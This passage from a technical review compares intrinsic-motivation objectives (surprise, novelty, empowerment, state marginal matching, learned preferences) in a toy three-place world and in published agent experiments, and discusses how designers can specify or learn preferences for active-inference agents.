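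The outcome depends a good deal on the modeller's decisions, including the rule for choosing actions. If the current pattern counts as a hidden state, seeing it provides log 8 = 2.08 nats of information, and the screen ties with the wall at 1.10. If the agent learns preferences about which place it is in rather than what it sees there, the wall loses its advantage over the workshop. An agent that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−G) initially goes to the wall 47% of the time, to the workshop 47% and to the screen 6%, because four actions lead to the workshop.

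State marginal matching gives a different result with the same history. If the agent keeps its past distribution as a fixed target, it spends a third of its time in each place. With a uniform target over the 13 outcomes, it spends 8/13 of its time at the screen, 4/13 at the workshop and 1/13 at the wall.

An agent that maximises the variety of its actions and outcomes together, as in the maximum occupancy principle, divides its time in the same way. If it maximises only the variety of its actions, it uses all six actions equally often and spends two-thirds of its time in the workshop.

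An agent rewarded for prediction error goes to the screen because the screen still surprises it by 2.08 nats per period, while the wall and the workshop never surprise it. An agent rewarded for information gain about its model has nothing left to learn, so it has no preference.

What an empowerment-maximizing agent pursues depends on which actions count. If only the actions available after it arrives count, its empowerment is log 4 (1.39 nats) in the workshop and zero elsewhere, so it goes to the workshop. If the choice of place also counts, the agent has six distinguishable actions in every period. Its empowerment is then log 6 (1.79 nats) everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any place.

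A goal-conditioned agent can practise reaching each of the 13 outcomes. It reaches grey and the lamps whenever it tries, but when its goal is a pattern, it can only go to the screen, where the right pattern appears one time in eight. With equally likely goals, it succeeds 46% of the time, and the mutual information between goal and outcome is

I(S; G) = log 13 − (8/13) log 8 = 1.29 nats

The best distribution gives a probability of 1/6 to grey, 1/6 to each lamp, and 1/6 to the eight patterns combined. The mutual information rises to log 6, or 1.79 nats, and the success rate to 85%. The agent now practises in the workshop two-thirds of the time. Skew-Fit, which does not check whether its goals are reachable, would keep all 13 goals equally likely.

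| Objective | Wall | Screen | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, learned preferences | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Surprise minimisation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching its past distribution | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Matching a uniform target over outcomes | 8% | 62% | 31% |
| Variety of actions and outcomes | 8% | 62% | 31% |
| Variety of actions only | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Prediction error | 0% | 100% | 0% |
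| Information gain | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Empowerment from the buttons | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Equally likely goals | 8% | 62% | 31% |
| Goals with the highest mutual information | 17% | 17% | 67% |

### Where simulated agents settle

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison in larger worlds. Each world had 100 states, arranged as corridors and four rooms. In the "stochastic" room, moves could lead to a random neighbouring state. The "source" room had 50 extra one-way exits to other parts of the world, the "sink" room had 50 extra one-way entrances, and the fourth room had no special features. The agents started with no knowledge of the world and ran for 10,000 steps in 50 such worlds. The researchers then repeated the test with agents that had a correct model from the start.

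Several results match the three-place example. Agents that sought surprise eventually spent much of their time in the stochastic room, like the prediction-error agent at the screen. Agents that sought novelty were rewarded by the negative log of how often they had visited a state, and they soon spread their visits almost evenly. With a correct model, agents that sought empowerment spent most of their time in the source room, where they had the most distinct options.

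While they were still learning, however, the empowerment-seeking agents mostly stayed in places they had already visited, usually the sink room. Their model initially gave every untried action the same predicted results, so unexplored places seemed to offer no control. In the three-place world, an agent that had never pressed the buttons would calculate an empowerment of zero for the workshop and have no reason to go there. Gruaz and colleagues call this measure "naive empowerment" and point out that most work on empowerment assumes the agent already knows how its world behaves.

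Agents that sought information gain explored effectively, then drifted towards random behaviour as the reward disappeared. When an objective has no preference, where the agent goes depends on the layout of the world. In these worlds, random behaviour led mostly to the sink room, which was easy to enter and hard to leave. In the three-place world, an agent choosing at random among the six actions would spend two-thirds of its time in the workshop because the workshop has more buttons.

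None of the six rewards in the study favoured familiar outcomes, so none of its agents is equivalent to one with learned preferences. The empowerment-seeking agents stayed in known areas because their models were poor, and they behaved differently with a correct model. A correct model would not remove Pepper's preference for walls, since that preference comes from the counts and not from a mistaken prediction.

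The study also shows why it is hard to predict an agent's destination from its reward signal. When Gruaz and colleagues calculated all the rewards along the path of a randomly moving agent that was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. Both were high for untried actions and low for familiar, predictable ones. Yet agents that pursued surprise eventually behaved quite differently from agents that pursued information gain.

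The researchers then tested how useful each reward was in 135 types of world. Information gain was best on average for discovering states and learning an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three measures. However, the layout of the world could reverse the ranking. Novelty-seekers were among the fastest to discover states when most of the states formed a line, but among the slowest when the states formed a branching tree, because there they sometimes went to states they knew to be rare instead of trying unknown actions.

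The best intrinsic reward also depended on what the agent had to do later. Information-seekers were quickest to find a reward that was present from the start. They were also quickest to reach one that appeared after 2,000 steps if the researchers told them where it was. Novelty-seekers did best when a late reward appeared without warning, because they had kept returning to every part of the world. A designer who knows which situation to expect can choose a more suitable objective.

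These comparisons show what the rewards can do under favourable conditions. The agents had perfect memories and planned with explicit models. For the performance tests, the researchers also tuned the randomness of each agent's choices to the reward, the measure and the type of world.

### Getting an agent to light the third lamp

Suppose a person wants each agent in the three-place world to light the third lamp. The person can instruct some agents to do this, but for others has to change the objective, the agent's experience or the world.

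| Agent | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned | Give the third lamp as the goal |
| Skill discovery | Try the skill labels until one lights the third lamp |
| State marginal matching | Put all the target's probability on the third lamp and train again |
| Learned preferences | Raise the third lamp's count above grey's |
| Curiosity | Make the lamp behave in a new way, or add a separate reward |
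| Empowerment | Add a separate reward for pressing the third button |

The empowerment agent is already in the right place, but potential empowerment rewards it for having the buttons available, which gives it no reason to press a particular one. Curiosity can bring an agent to the lamp for a time, but the attraction fades if the agent can learn the lamp's new behaviour.

Pepper has no reward function, which *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* describes as the "only clear communication channel" through which a designer can control the agent. The paper concludes that Pepper would be unsuitable for applications such as autonomous vehicles unless people established precise preferences under supervision.

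A designer keeps some indirect control by choosing the categories, the initial counts and the agent's early experience, but later experience can override these choices. In the three-place world, adding 19 to the third lamp's count brings it to 25, just above grey's 24, so the agent goes to light the lamp. If something first holds the agent at the wall for two periods, grey's count reaches 26 and the agent stays there. A much larger initial count would amount to a preference set by hand.

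### Using a target to rule something out

A fixed target can also specify what an agent should avoid. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues suggested doing this by giving dangerous states a low probability, but how strongly the agent avoids those states depends on the objective.

Suppose the screen is dangerous, and the designer gives it a probability of 1%, with 49.5% each for the wall and the workshop. An agent that maximises the expected log probability of these places never goes to the screen. An agent that matches the distribution treats the 1% as a target and does best when it spends 1% of its time there. Never going there would worsen its score by only 0.01 nats, so it has a weak incentive to visit a dangerous place.

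Setting the probability to zero turns the quota into a ban, because any chance of visiting the screen makes the divergence infinite. This works if the agent can be certain of staying away. If a faulty motor might take it to the screen whatever it does, every plan has an infinite divergence, so a careful plan scores the same as a reckless one.

Adding the log of the target to a curiosity reward creates another difficulty, because the penalty has to outweigh the bonus. The screen earns the prediction-error agent 2.08 nats per period, so the agent will prefer the workshop only if the target makes it more than eight times as probable as the screen. A target of 10% for the screen and 45% each for the wall and the workshop disfavors the screen, but the agent would still go there. Before choosing the target, the designer therefore needs to know how large the curiosity bonus can become.

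### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

Even when a designer specifies the preferences completely, their form affects how closely the agent follows them. In their 3×3 grid experiments, Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of specifying the goal. A "hard" preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a "soft" one spread the probability according to each square's distance from the target. With "goal shaping", the agent had a separate preference for each time step, which marked out a route, instead of one preference for the whole episode.

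Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. The agents chose among 256 four-move sequences, only six of which led to the goal.

| | With goal shaping | Without goal shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth | At the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the 17th episode | At the goal 15% of the time |

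An agent that never failed would be at the goal 20% of the time, since it could arrive only on the last of the five steps. The unshaped agents therefore succeeded in roughly three-quarters of their episodes with soft preferences and slightly fewer with hard ones. That difference is too small to be strong evidence that either is better.

Shaping had a much larger effect. The shaped agents generally kept to one route, which gave the designer more control, but the designer had to know a good route in advance.

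A simpler case with three squares helps explain why soft preferences made the shaped agents less reliable. The hard preference gives the target square a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The soft preference gives the target 0.50 and the other two 0.25 each. The table shows the risk, KL( Q(s) || P(s) ), of three plans.

| Preference | Certain to reach the target | Certain to end on another square | Equally likely to end on any square |
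|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.02 | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| Soft | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.06 |

The hard preference gives the lowest risk to the plan that is certain to reach the target, while the soft preference gives it to the uncertain plan, because no plan with a certain outcome can match a spread-out distribution. The soft preference therefore partly rewards the agent for not knowing where it will end up. In the grid experiment, plans made by agents with soft, shaped preferences settled at risks between 2 and 4 nats, and risk did not clearly separate the plans that reached the goal from those that did not.

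Soft preferences have an advantage when there is no shaping, because they give the agent some credit for squares near the goal. Torresan and colleagues suggest using them to limit the misleadingly good scores that rarely tried plans can receive. But the table shows that uncertainty can lower a plan's risk under either kind of preference.

Many of the unshaped agents reached the goal only because of the rule they used to choose actions. Some plans that missed the goal scored better than all six that reached it, so an agent that followed its single best plan would often have failed. Instead, the agents added up the probabilities of all the plans with the same next action and took the action with the highest total. Enough plans included moving down or right next that most agents reached the goal. A designer who knew an agent's preference but not this rule could have predicted the wrong behaviour.

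### Learning preferences from demonstrations

A designer may be able to demonstrate a good route without being able to write it down. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) use the example of a car that is too weak to drive straight up the side of a valley to its goal. It must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed, but a preference centred on the goal counts against reversing because it takes the car further away.

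Their agent instead learns a preference for what should come next, p(o′ | o), from pairs of successive observations in an expert's trajectories. It then receives the reward

r = log p(o′ | o) + information gain

This reward favours reversing at the points where the expert reversed. Shin and colleagues also show that, for an agent that takes the best action at each step, expected free energy follows almost the same recursive equation as the value function in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with the opposite sign. Standard algorithms can therefore optimise it, and three of them learned to balance a pole on a cart using this reward.

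In the three-place world, a preference about the next observation can capture a routine that overall counts miss. Suppose a person demonstrates alternating between the grey wall and the third lamp. Overall counts give grey and the lamp a probability of 1/2 each, so an agent seeking the most likely outcomes has no reason to alternate. A preference about the next observation gives the lamp a probability of 1 after grey, and grey a probability of 1 after the lamp, so the agent follows the routine.

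With 5,000 pairs of observations per task, the learned preferences worked better than a single preference for the goal. The difference was greatest for the car in the valley, where the agent with the single preference learned little. The information-gain term made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to slow early learning in the pole-balancing task, possibly because the agent's model was still poor.

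Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ways of learning from experts. Their method did better on both tasks than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which directly copies the expert's actions, did about as well as their method with the car and better with the pole. The case for learning preferences instead of copying actions is therefore not very strong on these simple tasks.

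Shin and colleagues fit the preference before the agent starts learning to act and then leave it unchanged, so time spent at a wall cannot overturn it, whereas with Pepper it could. But the demonstrations provide little information about situations the expert never encountered. If the person in the three-place world never visited the screen, the data contain no example of what to do after seeing a pattern. Small mistakes can take an agent into such situations, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

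*R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by updating the preferences with the agent's own experience. Learning starts from a small set of demonstrations. After each episode, the agent scores every state. The scores are positive if the episode succeeded, highest at the goal and lower for earlier states, and negative if it failed, most negative at the end. Training moves the predicted preferred states towards those with positive scores and away from those with negative ones.

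With Pepper, repeated failures could make failure more attractive. R-AIF's scores prevent this, but they require a signal that distinguishes success from failure. The R-AIF agent also receives a task reward. Its objective also differs from the usual expected free energy by penalising information gain about the model's parameters, which favours actions whose results the agent can predict confidently.

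R-AIF can also turn each preferred state into an image, so a person can see what the agent is aiming for at that moment. This would be a more useful check on an agent's preferences than inspecting a count for "category 25". Nguyen and colleagues report that, on robotic tasks with rare rewards, their agent learned faster and more stably than DreamerV3, a leading model-based reinforcement learning system at the time.

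A designer can also steer an agent by rewarding only the desired outcome. *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (2021) describes an active inference agent that learns its preferences from a sparse task reward, so it must work out for itself which earlier states are worth reaching.

*Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* combines a task reward with five demonstrations per task. Its model predicts the states that a successful attempt would pass through, and keeps a mixture of such paths because several routes can lead to the same goal. The agent's reward at each imagined step is

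R = r_o − (r_p − r_o) + αH

where r_o is the task reward the model predicts for the agent's own path, r_p is the reward it predicts for the preferred path, and H is the entropy of the predicted next state, with a very small weight α. The difference r_p − r_o is the "preference regret". If the agent expects 0.6 and the preferred path promises 0.9, the regret is 0.3, which reduces the reward to 0.3 before the entropy bonus.

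It is unclear how much this term steers the agent. The formula simplifies to 2r_o − r_p + αH. If the agent's actions cannot change the preferred path, they cannot change r_p either, so subtracting it does not affect the agent's choices. The regret then only doubles the weight of the task reward relative to the entropy bonus. The demonstrations can still influence the agent because the policy receives the preferred state as an input and training also encourages it to copy the expert's actions.

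The complete system had an average success rate of 88% across 32 simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 52% for DreamerV3 combined with behavioural cloning. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on 24 tasks, but only 8% of the time at inserting a peg from the side. The margins were smaller on two robot arms. One arm reached its target in 34% of attempts, compared with 29% for the best alternative, and the other picked up a block in 89%, compared with 81%.
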